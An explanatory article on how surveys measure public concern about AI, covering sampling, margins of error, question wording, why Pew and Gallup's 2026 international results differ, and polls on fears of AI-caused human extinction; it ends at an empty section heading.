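# Public concern about advanced AI: how it differs between countries and how it changes over time

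## How surveys of public concern about AI are made

Public concern about artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people report when pollsters ask them about the technology. Polling organisations have asked such questions in more than 140 countries. The answers can be hard to interpret, as one US series shows. In December 2022, 38% of US adults felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, according to Pew Research Center (2026), a polling and research organisation in Washington. By August 2023 the figure was 52%. It then moved by no more than two points and was 52% again in June 2026, while AI systems became far more capable.

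A flat line like this could mean several things. Telling them apart requires knowing whom pollsters survey, whether they return to the same people, and how much a result can vary by chance.

### Choosing whom to ask

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random, so that every member of the population has a known chance of selection, which must be above zero according to ABC News' *Sampling Error*. In practice, pollsters start from a list that covers nearly everybody. For its American surveys, Pew uses the Postal Service's file of residential addresses, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population. Pew writes to a random set of households and asks the adult with the next birthday in each to fill in a questionnaire. The questionnaire ends with an invitation to join the American Trends Panel, a standing pool of roughly 10,000 adults who take surveys regularly for small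 payments. People cannot volunteer for the panel, according to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*.

Most people selected at random don't answer, though. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives the losses at each step for the June 2026 survey. About 12% of the people Pew approached answered the recruitment questionnaire. Of those Pew then invited to join the panel, 74% agreed, and 40% of those who joined were still active by June 2026. Of the active members Pew selected for the survey, 86% completed it. Multiplying these four rates gives an overall response rate of 3%.

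Pew tries to correct for this by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more heavily than others' until the sample matches the population on known traits. These traits include age, education, race, religion, how people voted in 2024 and whether they do volunteer work. They also include how often people use the internet, which matters here because people who avoid technology may well avoid an online survey about it. Pew now lets panel members answer by telephone, and 126 of the 3,488 people in the June 2026 survey did. Weighting works to the extent that, within each group, the people who answer think like the people who don't, which no pollster can fully check.

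For an opt-in panel, a company recruits volunteers online, usually in return for money or points, and sends them surveys. This is fast and cheap, and it can produce very large samples. But nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in the panel, and Gallup, the American polling company, notes that this breaks the assumptions behind the usual calculations of error. The pollster has to rely on weighting or a statistical model to generalize from the volunteers to the wider population.

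Pollsters disagree about how much worse opt-in results are. Dutwin (2025) writes that opt-in estimates are often close to the truth for a whole country but less stable for particular groups, especially Hispanic respondents and adults under 30. He has a stake in the answer because he runs AmeriSpeak, a probability panel that competes with opt-in panels, though his concession about national estimates goes against that interest. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body, prefers probability samples, but it acknowledged in *Understanding a "credibility interval"* (2012) that many probability polls have high refusal rates and some are badly designed.

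Online surveys can use either probability samples or opt-in panels, whose members volunteer. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, surveyed 2,015 American adults in October 2026 through an online probability panel that the polling company Ipsos recruits by post from random addresses. Ipsos also runs large opt-in panels, so readers cannot tell from the firm's name alone which kind a poll used.

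An online panel can only include people who are online, which matters most outside rich countries. Nearly everybody in Sweden is online, but a large part of the population in Nigeria or India is not, and those left out are disproportionately old, rural and poor. People who join survey panels are a narrower group still. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that in a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, the Nigerian respondents were more urban and more educated than Nigerians in general. They therefore probably had more contact with AI.

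Weighting does little to fix this problem, because a few villagers with internet access would have to represent millions of people without it. The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries held up after they controlled for age and education, but those controls cannot show how people without internet access would have answered. Pollsters usually have to call these people or visit them at home.

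### Asking again later

Surveys can measure change in two ways. One is the repeated cross-section, in which the pollster asks a new sample of people the same question each time. The Swiss part of the International Social Survey Programme (described below) is an example. According to SWISSUbase, a Swiss data archive, the 2024 survey began with 5,943 people, each with the same chance of selection, and 3,030 of them gave a valid interview, a response rate of 51%.

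A panel study surveys the same people at two or more dates and compares each person's answers. Suppose half of a country was worried about AI last year and half is worried this year. Perhaps nobody changed their mind, or perhaps a fifth of the population became worried and another fifth stopped worrying. A panel study can distinguish these two cases, but a repeated cross-section, which surveys a new sample each time, cannot.

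People drop out of panel studies, and those who stay may differ from those who leave. Being asked about a subject may also make people more interested in it, an effect called panel conditioning. Pew checks for this by comparing new panel members with existing ones, and reports that most studies, including one of its own, find no serious harm to the data.

Researchers can use a standing panel such as Pew's either to compare successive samples or to follow the same people over time. For its June 2026 survey, Pew sampled 4,069 panel members, and its published trend compares that group's overall results with those of earlier groups. This works much like a repeated cross-section, although the groups partly overlap. Pew also keeps each member's answers over the years, so a researcher could follow the people who took both of two surveys. The word "panel" in a description of a Pew survey therefore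 doesn't necessarily mean that anyone tracked individuals.

### The margin of error

Even a perfect random sample will miss the true figure by a little. The margin of error describes how far off it is likely to be through chance alone, usually at the 95% level: if a pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results would fall within the margin of the true value. For a simple random sample the formula is

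margin = 1.96 × √( p × (1 − p) / n )

where p is the share giving an answer, written as a proportion, and n is the number of people who answered. The margin is widest when opinion splits evenly. With 1,000 people and p = 0.5 it comes to 3.1 percentage points. Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many interviews.

For the 3,488 people in Pew's June 2026 survey, the formula gives a margin of error of just under 1.7 points. Pew reports 1.8 points. The difference comes mostly from weighting, which makes estimates less precise because some people's answers count more than others'. Margins are wider for groups within a sample. In the same survey, the margin is 2.8 points for the 1,568 people who do not use AI chatbots. In an ordinary poll of 1,000 people, it is about 8 points for a group that makes up 15% of the population.

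A change between two surveys has a margin of its own, larger than that of either survey, because both figures can be off and can be off in opposite directions. The political scientist Charles Franklin (2002), in *The 'Margin of Error' for Differences in Polls*, sets out the rule, which comes down to this:

margin of the difference = √( first margin² + second margin² )

Suppose a pollster finds 40% of people worried in spring, with a margin of error of 3 points, and 44% worried in autumn, with a margin of 4. The margin for the change is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. The 4-point rise is smaller than that, so chance alone could have produced it. Comparing the rise with only the first survey's margin would make it look like a real shift in opinion. If the two surveys have equal margins, the margin for the difference is 1.41 times either one. The same calculation applies when comparing two countries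 in the same year.

In the invented case, worry may also really have risen, since the data fit anything from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 9. Two surveys cannot settle whether a change inside the margin of error is real, though people often misread such a change as proof that nothing happened. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* points out that a gradual rise across several polls can be good evidence of a trend even when each step is too small to count by itself. Scanning a table of 30 countries for large changes calls for the opposite caution, because at the 95% level about one comparison in twenty will exceed the margin by chance.

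The rule assumes that the two samples are independent. When a pollster draws both from one standing panel, some people are in both samples. Someone who was worried last year will probably be worried this year, so part of the sampling error cancels out and the rule somewhat overstates the margin of error. The rule also does not apply to the gap between two answers in a single survey, such as "concerned" and "excited". That gap has a separate formula, and its margin can be up to twice the margin for one answer.

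This arithmetic has no firm basis for opt-in panels. Some pollsters instead publish a "credibility interval", a range calculated from a statistical model of how the volunteers relate to the public. It looks like a margin of error, such as plus or minus 3 points, but it is only as good as the model, and AAPOR warned that there is no easy way to validate such models. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, reminded AAPOR's members that the association's own guidance calls a margin of sampling error for an opt-in sample "misleading".

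The margin of error covers only the chance variation that comes from surveying a sample. If people misunderstand a question, or a group never answers, the result can be off by more than the margin, and a larger sample doesn't fix this. In surveys about AI, question wording is the biggest of these problems.

### The main survey programmes

Most survey questions about AI have been asked only once. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) draws on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies between 2014 and 2023, and identifies the lack of high-quality tracking studies as a critical gap. Comparisons across years or countries therefore rely on a few survey programmes.

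Pew Research Center funds and designs two of these surveys, the American Trends Panel and the Global Attitudes Survey. The American Trends Panel has existed since 2014 and covers only the United States. Pew has used it to ask about concern over AI since November 2021, with slightly different wording in that first survey. The Global Attitudes Survey dates from 2002 and covers a changing set of countries, including 25 in spring 2025, when Pew asked about AI. *How People Around the World View AI* describes a mix of telephone, face-to-face and online interviews with national samples. For the online interviews, Pew used a probability-based panel in Australia and its own in the United States, rather than opt-in samples (Pew Research Center, 2025).

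The Ipsos AI Monitor is the best-known yearly comparison. Ipsos has run it since 2022, and the 2025 edition covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries. It relies mainly on online panels of volunteers. Ipsos cautions that in many middle-income countries its respondents are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population, and that their answers reflect the views of the "connected" part of the population. The list of countries has changed from year to year, so the worldwide average can move because a country joined or left.

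Gallup has surveyed Americans about AI every year since 2023 with Bentley University, using a panel that it recruits at random. It also runs the World Poll, a separate and much larger survey that began in 2005, in which interviewers reach random samples by telephone or in person. In 2026 Gallup, in partnership with Microsoft, added AI questions to the World Poll in more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho, in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, report that Gallup first tested draft questions on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. As a result, anyone who has never heard of AI skips the questions about attitudes, so in a country where few people know of AI, the answers to those questions will describe only that minority.

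The International Social Survey Programme (ISSP) is a network of academic institutes, mostly with separate national funding, that agree on a common questionnaire each year. It started with five countries in 1985, according to GESIS's *Welcome to the International Social Survey Programme*, and its largest dataset covers 42. ISSP (2022) requires every member to survey a national probability sample of people, who answer face to face or fill in the questionnaire themselves. These strict standards make the programme slow. The drafting group finished work on ISSP's *Digital Societies I* (2023), the questionnaire for the 2024 round, in August 2023, only nine months after the release of ChatGPT. The Swiss interviews ran from February to July 2024, and other countries set their own dates.

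The Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British safety charity, has paid Gallup to run the World Risk Poll every two years since 2019. In the first poll, Gallup interviewed random samples totalling about 150,000 people in 142 countries, by telephone or in person. The poll has included questions about AI from the start, and for many countries it is the only survey programme with data from before AI chatbots became popular.

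## What "concern" means in different survey questions

News reports use the word "concern" for answers to different questions. One pollster asks whether AI makes people nervous, another whether they feel more concerned than excited, and others whether AI will do more harm than good or destroy jobs. A person can sound worried in one answer and cheerful in another without contradicting themselves.

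### Four kinds of question

The simplest questions ask about a single feeling. In its yearly AI Monitor, Ipsos asks people whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous. In 2026, 62% of Britons agreed, against an average of 50% across 32 countries, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. People who agree may also have stronger positive feelings about AI. Other pollsters offer a list of feelings. When YouGov surveyed 17 markets in December 2024, 22% of people described themselves as cautious about AI's growing role in everyday life, 17% as concerned, 16% as optimistic and 7% as excited.

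A balance question asks people to weigh two feelings. Pew asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. Pew Research Center (2026) rotates the first two answers, because the order of options can influence what people choose, and always puts "equally" last. The result shows only which feeling is stronger, so a mildly uneasy person who feels no excitement counts as more concerned, while someone who is frightened of AI but even more excited about it does not.

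Judgement questions are about what AI does or will do, rather than how people feel about it. Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, and in 2026 Gallup reported that 47% of adults under 30 thought it did. When Quinnipiac University asked a similar question in March 2026, 55% of Americans expected more harm and 34% expected more good, according to *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), an article for the data website Our World in Data. Some judgement questions offer a wider range of answers. For Pew Research Center's *Younger adults are more wary of AI’s potential impact on society*, people rated AI's impact over the next 20 years from very positive to very negative, and could also answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure".

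Positive judgements of AI and nervousness about it can rise together. Ipsos also asks whether AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* reports that the worldwide share who agreed rose from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while the share who said these products made them nervous also rose, to 52%. People can be nervous about something they expect to do them good, as many are about surgery.

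Finally, pollsters ask about named harms, such as lost jobs, damage to the environment or a threat to human survival. In Pew's 37-country survey of 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, according to TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026). Such expectations can be common among people who feel fairly relaxed about AI overall. In both South Korea and Australia, 76% of people expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates, the highest share in the survey. Yet on Pew's balance question, 53% of Australians were more concerned than excited, the largest share of any country surveyed, while in South Korea the excited outnumbered the concerned. The figures for both countries come from АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of Pew's results.

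Answers about a single harm can depend on whether the question is about respondents themselves or society as a whole. In Britain, 56% told Ipsos that AI would make the job market worse over the next three to five years, but only 22% thought it was likely to replace them in their own job. Worry about particular harms can also grow while the overall balance of concern and excitement hardly changes. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited rose by just two points between June 2025 and June 2026. But *Americans' Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), using a Pew survey of 5,273 adults in October, reports a sharp rise in the shares who expect AI to harm the environment and school education.

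The share of Americans who count as worried therefore depends heavily on the kind of question:

| Kind of question | Answer counted as worried | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| One feeling | "Concerned" about AI's growing role (YouGov, December 2024) | 26% |
| Balance of feelings | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center, June 2026) | 52% |
| Judgement | AI will do more harm than good (Quinnipiac, March 2026, in Roser) | 55% |
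| Named harm | AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew, 2026, in TechSpot) | 71% |

The polls also differ in date and sample, so wording does not explain all of the variation in results. Still, there are reputable polls that support describing Americans as calm about AI and others that support describing them as alarmed.

### Feeling worried and excited at once

Because Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, people can report both. In its 2026 survey, 63% of Indians said that AI products and services made them nervous and 79% said that they were excited by them. The two shares add up to 142%, so a good many people must have agreed with both statements. The smallest possible overlap is

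overlap = share nervous + share excited − 100%

which for India is 42%. The largest is 63%, if every nervous Indian was also excited.

In Britain, 62% were nervous and 29% excited. These add up to less than 100%, so they could be two separate groups. The 32-country averages of 50% nervous and 51% excited are consistent with an overlap of only 1%. However, Ipsos has the individual answers, and its *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) states that in many cases the same people feel both.

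Some of the Indian overlap may come from the question format. Ipsos presents nervousness and excitement as two statements to agree or disagree with, so people who tend to agree with statements regardless of what they feel will be counted as both nervous and excited. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024), a paper on the use of surveys in AI research, lists this tendency, called acquiescence, among the known problems with surveys.

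But people volunteer mixed feelings even when a question asks them to pick one. In test interviews for its World Poll, Gallup asked "does AI make you feel more hopeful or more worried?", and Lau and Nugroho report that many of the 48 participants would not choose. An Indian woman called herself "70% hopeful and 30% worried". A South African man was proud of ChatGPT, which he counted as his company's fifteenth employee, but he was also uneasy about jobs in his country and afraid that "this thing is gonna kill us". A British participant was not so worried personally but did worry about people starting their careers. Forty-eight interviews can't show how common such mixed feelings are, but they led Gallup to drop the either/or question. Its World Poll now asks people to say yes or no to each of several feelings, including happy, sad and worried.

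### The middle option

Pew's balance question includes a middle option, "equally concerned and excited", which 37% of Americans chose in June 2026. This option fits people who are very excited and very nervous, as well as people who feel a little of each. Because Pew offers no "neither" answer, it is also the nearest fit for people with no feelings about AI, unless they skip the question. And some people in any survey pick whatever answer will do, which survey researchers call satisficing. The 37% probably includes all of these groups, and the question can't distinguish people with strong mixed feelings from people who are indifferent.

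Mixed feelings are also lost when people answer that they are more excited than concerned, or the reverse. If the Indian woman from Gallup's interviews answered Pew's question, she would presumably say she was more excited than concerned, and the result would not show that she was also 30% worried.

The share of people who say they are more concerned than excited about AI can rise because excitement fades, even if nobody becomes more worried. In Britain, the share who told Ipsos that AI products excited them fell by 8 percentage points between 2025 and 2026. If the survey had asked whether people were more concerned or more excited, some of that fall would probably have appeared as a rise in concern.

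The middle option matters even more outside the United States. In Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries, a median of 34% of adults were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited and 42% chose the middle option. The median is the figure for the country in the middle of the ranking. The middle option was the most common answer in 15 countries. Bangladesh is an extreme case in the 2026 survey. АПН reports that 10% of people there were more excited and even fewer were more concerned, so roughly four in five must have chosen the middle option or given no opinion. Calling such a country excited on balance is accurate but not very informative.

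The same result can support opposite headlines because so many people are in the middle. In the United States in June 2026, 52% of adults were more concerned than excited, and 37% were equally concerned and excited. So 89% were at least as concerned as excited, while 46% were at least as excited as concerned.

When pollsters leave out a middle answer, the positive answer seems to gain most. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked Americans about harm and good in the spring of 2026, and both used probability samples. Gallup offered a middle answer, and only 9% chose the positive one, according to Roser. In Quinnipiac's poll, 34% chose the positive answer, and only 11% gave neither of the two main answers. The comparison is imperfect because Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, Gallup surveyed them online, and the questions were not identical. But it suggests that a fair number of the people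 in the middle would lean towards "more good" if pressed. It also makes a ratio such as Pew's 52% to 9%, more than five to one, look less dramatic, since Quinnipiac's was about 1.6 to one.

### What people picture when they hear "AI"

People answering the same question about AI may have different things in mind. Pew Research Center (2023) began its survey by explaining that AI "is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do", such as recognizing speech or pictures. Gallup tried a similarly abstract definition in test interviews and found that it confused people more than it helped. Without prompting, participants mostly thought of chatbots, and some South Africans said "ChatGPT" when they meant AI in general. For the World Poll, Gallup therefore defines AI by what people do with it, such as writing text or creating images, and names tools that people in each country are likely to know.

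How worried people sound about AI may depend on which of its effects they have in mind. In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether they agreed with Ipsos's statement that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. An AI interviewer then asked what they had been thinking about. Most had considered only effects on individuals, such as saving time or finding information. Of these, 62% agreed with the statement and 10% disagreed. The other 36% of the sample had thought at least partly about society, including jobs, privacy and the power of large companies. Of these, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

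Second Raven's evidence does not fully support its conclusion that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind. People gave their reasons after they had answered, so someone who already disliked AI may have cited lost jobs just to explain their answer. Second Raven also promotes AI interviews as a remedy for the faults of standard polls. Its overall result, 50% agreeing and 20% disagreeing, differed considerably from the Ipsos result it set out to explain, in which Americans split 42% to 41%. Still, the gap between the two groups is large enough to take seriously. It would help explain why people who like using a chatbot tell another pollster that they are concerned.

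A split-sample experiment is a better way to test the effect of wording. The pollster gives different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of one sample, so any difference beyond chance must come from the wording. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked 2,000 Americans whether the technology should be carefully managed. Some read about "AI", some about "robots" and some about "AI and robots", and the choice of term did not change the responses. This is some evidence that the label matters little, but the question is a poor measure of worry because enthusiasts and worriers can both agree that a technology needs careful management. The experiment also took place years before most people had used a chatbot.

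### Pew and Gallup in September 2026

Two large international surveys show how much these choices can matter. Pew published its findings from 37 countries on 17 September 2026. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes pessimism about jobs and inequality, and growing concern in some places. Five days later, Gallup published the first AI results from its World Poll, also from 37 countries, in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026). *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more adults expressed positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries. In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that negative feelings led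 in three countries, the United States, Egypt and Palestine.

In most countries Pew surveyed, more people were mainly concerned about AI than mainly excited. АПН names only five exceptions: Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

Part of the explanation is that the two surveys did not cover the same 37 countries. Pew's list included Germany and France, for which Gallup did not yet have results. Worry tends to be higher in rich Western countries, so a survey that includes more of them will find more worry. But this can't be the main reason, because the results also seem to differ within individual countries. Pew found that 50% of people in Canada were more concerned than excited, one of the highest shares anywhere. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up its results, told Gault that Canada, Britain and the Netherlands were near the top for worry in Gallup's data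 too. If they were among Gallup's 37 countries, as his remark implies, then positive feelings still led in all three.

The form of the question can produce exactly this result. Gallup asks about each feeling separately, so a person who is both happy and worried adds to both totals. Pew makes that person choose a side or the middle. An imaginary country of 100 people shows how far apart the results can be:

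| People | Number | With separate yes/no questions | With a balance question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and worried, but more worried | 40 | Positive and negative | More concerned |
| Happy only | 30 | Positive | More excited |
| Worried only | 20 | Negative | More concerned |
| Neither | 10 | Neither | Equally, or no answer |

Suppose people in a country answer both kinds of question without changing their views. On separate questions, 70 people report a positive feeling and 60 a negative one, so positive feelings lead. On a balance question, 60 say they are more concerned and 30 say they are more excited, so concern leads.

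Asking about each feeling separately does not always produce a positive result, however. Ipsos also does this, and in Britain it found twice as many people nervous as excited. The choice of words probably matters as well. "Excited" is a strong word, and people in YouGov's survey were more than twice as likely to call themselves optimistic as excited. "Happy", one of the feelings on Gallup's list, may also be easier to admit to. "Concerned" is milder than "sad" and can mean little more than thinking something deserves attention. Asking people to choose between "concerned" and "excited" therefore makes the worried answer easier to give than the positive one.

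Respondents may also have had different things in mind. Pew asks about AI's "increased use" in daily life, which directs attention to a change in society. Gallup first describes useful tasks and familiar tools. If Second Raven is right that people judge their own tools more kindly than AI's effects on society, this would make Gallup's results more positive, but nobody has tested that effect on these two questions. Gallup's partner in the survey, Microsoft, sells AI products, though the reason Lau and Nugroho give for describing AI this way is that people in the test interviews found the abstract definition confusing.

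Who answers the question makes a smaller difference. Gallup skips people who have never heard of AI. A median of 81% of people were aware of AI tools, so this excludes about a fifth of the population in a typical country. In the US, Pew asks everyone, including the 10% who in 2023 had heard nothing at all about AI. If it does the same abroad, its results include people whom Gallup leaves out. Those people may well be warier, since Pew found in 2025 that people with less education, and those who go online less often, were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited. But people who have never heard of AI may mostly choose the middle option or say they don't know. The effect should be small in Canada or Britain, because few people there are likely to be unaware of AI.

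Sample quality explains the least of the difference between Pew's and Gallup's results, since neither organisation relies on opt-in panels. Gallup even directed part of the fieldwork for Pew's 2025 international survey, according to Pew Research Center.

Most of the conflict probably comes from differences between the questions, some from the country lists, and a little from Gallup's awareness filter. Measuring exactly how much each contributes would require another split-sample experiment, in which half of each national sample answers Pew's question and half answers Gallup's.

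Pew and Gallup also disagree less than the headlines suggest. Pew's report has a chapter on how widespread concern is in high-income countries, and Gallup wrote of a "Paradox of the Worried West". Both found more negative than positive views in the United States. They differ on countries where many people have mixed feelings.

Diego-Rosell pointed out that people under a lot of stress may report worry about almost anything, and suggested that this could partly explain Gallup's results from Egypt and Palestine. Gallup's data don't separate worry about AI from worry about life in general.

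### Whether wording changes which side leads

In the United States, whether negative views of AI outnumber positive ones mostly doesn't depend on how the question is worded. In November 2026, Max Roser published a comparison of five recent American surveys, all using probability samples. They came from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, and Ipsos, working for ABC News and *The Washington Post*. Some asked about feelings, others about harm or whether AI is good or bad for society, and some offered a middle answer. The shares varied a great deal, with 9% giving a positive answer in Gallup's survey and 34% in Quinnipiac's, but in all five surveys more people gave a negative answer than a positive one. Strong opinions also leaned negative, with 17% in the Ipsos survey calling AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".

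Five organisations with different questions are unlikely to have made the same mistake, so this is good evidence that American opinion leans negative. But the title of Roser's article, *No matter how you ask*, is slightly too strong. The Ipsos AI Monitor of 2025 found Americans evenly divided on whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, and when Second Raven repeated the question, the positive side led by 30 points. Roser left out opt-in panels, on which the AI Monitor mainly relies, for the sound reason that they can give badly biased results. As a result, his comparison doesn't include a question of this type, in which people are asked whether they agree with a favourable statement about products and services. The difference could come from the volunteers or from the wording, and it is hard to say which.

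Outside the United States, how concerned a country appears often depends on the question. On Pew's balance question in 2026, for example, 52% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, the same share as in the United States. But GZERO Media (2026) reports a different pattern when the polling firm Public First asked people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. Brazil was among the four most positive countries, along with Nigeria, Vietnam and India, while the United States and Canada were the most negative. The two Brazilian results don't necessarily conflict, because people may feel uneasy about AI in daily life and still expect their country to gain from it.

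Canada and Britain also seem to lean toward concern in some surveys and away from it in others, depending on whether Pew, Ipsos or Gallup is asking. Results are more consistent for the United States, which leans toward concern, and for Nigeria, which leans the other way. Nigerians were more excited than concerned in Pew's survey and the most positive of all in Public First's. Nigeria was also the only one of Pew's 37 countries where more people expected AI to create jobs than to destroy them, though only by 27% to 26%.

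Wording can most easily reverse a result when the two sides are close, as they often are. Across Ipsos's 32 countries, the average shares of nervous and excited people in 2026 differed by one percentage point.

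## Worry about human extinction and loss of control

Pollsters also ask whether the most advanced AI systems of the future could escape human control or even wipe out humanity. Some people who worry about this are otherwise quite content with AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of American adults from September, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 34% thought AI would do more good than harm in their day-to-day lives. At least 7% must therefore have given both answers.

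Worry about extinction also varies with age. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of Americans under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. But when Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, asked Americans in early 2025 whether AI poses significant danger, older people agreed most.

In April 2023, 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of people who never used them. Yet in June 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 51% of weekly users expected AI to be good for society and 27% expected it to be bad, while more Americans overall expected it to be bad than good. The frequent users in 2023 were early adopters, so they may not resemble today's users.

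### Four ways to measure it

A pollster can ask how concerned people are about extinction, how likely they think it is, or whether AI ranks among the main threats to humanity. A fourth way is to ask people what they think about AI and count how many bring up extinction themselves. The results are far apart:

| Measure | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Concern | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac, US, September 2026) | 73% |
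| Concern | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov, US, June 2025) | 43% |
| Likelihood | Extinction because of AI is likely (The Argument, US voters, June 2026) | 27% |
| Ranking | AI is among the three likeliest causes of extinction (YouGov, US, August 2025) | 16% |
| Unprompted | First thoughts about AI are apocalyptic (YouGov, Britain, 2023) | 17% |

Concern is the easiest of these to express, because people can be concerned about several things at once. In YouGov's 2023 survey, one in ten Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine threats on its list, and a quarter were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity. AI came fifth, at 46%, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

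In August 2025 YouGov asked Americans to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% picked robots or AI. Far more picked nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) or a pandemic (26%). Because respondents had only three picks, the share who chose AI depends on what else they fear. For example, 56% of Democrats picked climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans, so Republicans had more picks left for other causes.

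Answers about how likely extinction is depend heavily on the response scale. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes an online poll of 2,064 American adults that Public First conducted for Politico in September. When asked about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 17% called it almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. A journalist could therefore report that 63% see at least a moderate risk, or that 17% think humanity's destruction is almost certain.

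The gap between concern and perceived likelihood also shrinks when both questions offer a mild answer. In YouGov's 2023 survey, 44% thought AI was at least "somewhat likely" to end humanity, almost as many as the 46% who were concerned about it. Some people probably choose "somewhat likely" for anything they consider possible. So part of the gap in the table comes from pollsters using different scales.

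Many questions about likelihood also give no time frame, so people have to imagine their own. The time frame greatly affects their answers. In 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that humanity was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within ten years, and 51% said the same about the next thousand years.

Good data on unprompted worry are scarce. The closest figure comes from Britain, where YouGov (2023) found that when people thought about AI, 17% thought first of its apocalyptic potential and 52% of everyday implications, such as effects on jobs and society. In its article, YouGov does not explain whether people answered in their own words. If they chose from a list, the unprompted share is probably lower. Newspapers were also full of extinction warnings at the time, which may have raised the figure.

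Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely treat it as a pressing political issue. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. While 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, only 6% of all voters put AI among their top two issues. The 25% in the title thought extinction likely but did not put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, only slightly more than the roughly 5% of other voters who did.

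The title's "don't care" is too strong, though. Some of these voters may expect extinction only in a distant century, and others may think politicians can't prevent it. With only two choices, someone who takes the danger seriously could easily still choose the cost of living. But some people may have answered without thinking much about it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found extinction the weakest of the themes it tried.

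### What "73% concerned" means

Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all. The question was whether future AI systems "could potentially threaten" human survival, so people could be concerned without believing that this was likely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5%, for example, has good reason to be very concerned, even though they expect humanity to survive.

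The word "concerned" is ambiguous here as well. Some people will answer based on how likely they think the disaster is, and others based on how terrible it would be. Since nearly everybody would find human extinction terrible, the second reading raises the reported level of concern.

Public First's poll gives a better idea of how many people predict extinction. In that poll, conducted about two weeks before Quinnipiac published its results, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain. The Argument found that 27% thought extinction likely, which is a looser standard. The share of Americans who expect AI to wipe out humanity is therefore probably closer to a fifth than to three quarters.

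Some of the concern may also come from the survey questions themselves, since people seem to worry more when a pollster gives them something definite to picture. Early in its 2023 survey, before naming any causes, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so, though the general question covered both. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader event that contains it. But that fallacy is about probability, and people can worry more about a specific event without thinking it more probable.

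In Public First's poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development to reduce the risks and 31% wanted it to continue. A smaller share, 37%, called the risk significant or almost certain, so some of the people who favoured a pause must have considered the risk moderate at most.

Concern about human survival can also include the fear that people will use AI as a weapon to destroy humanity, which could happen without anyone losing control of the AI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% said people using AI to harm humanity and 33% said autonomous AI agents doing so. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen, and 12% gave no opinion. Many of the 73% may therefore have been thinking mainly about people misusing AI.

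But this was a forced choice, and those who chose human misuse may fear autonomous agents too. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll that asked about the danger separately, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Loss of control seems to be a common worry, though second to misuse. About 8 in 10 Americans want AI kept under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), but this is weak evidence of fear, since people who are relaxed about AI would presumably want it too.

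All of these September polls came shortly after an Anthropic researcher resigned and a senior colleague publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, and respondents may have been more anxious than usual. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes both events.

### How the answers have changed

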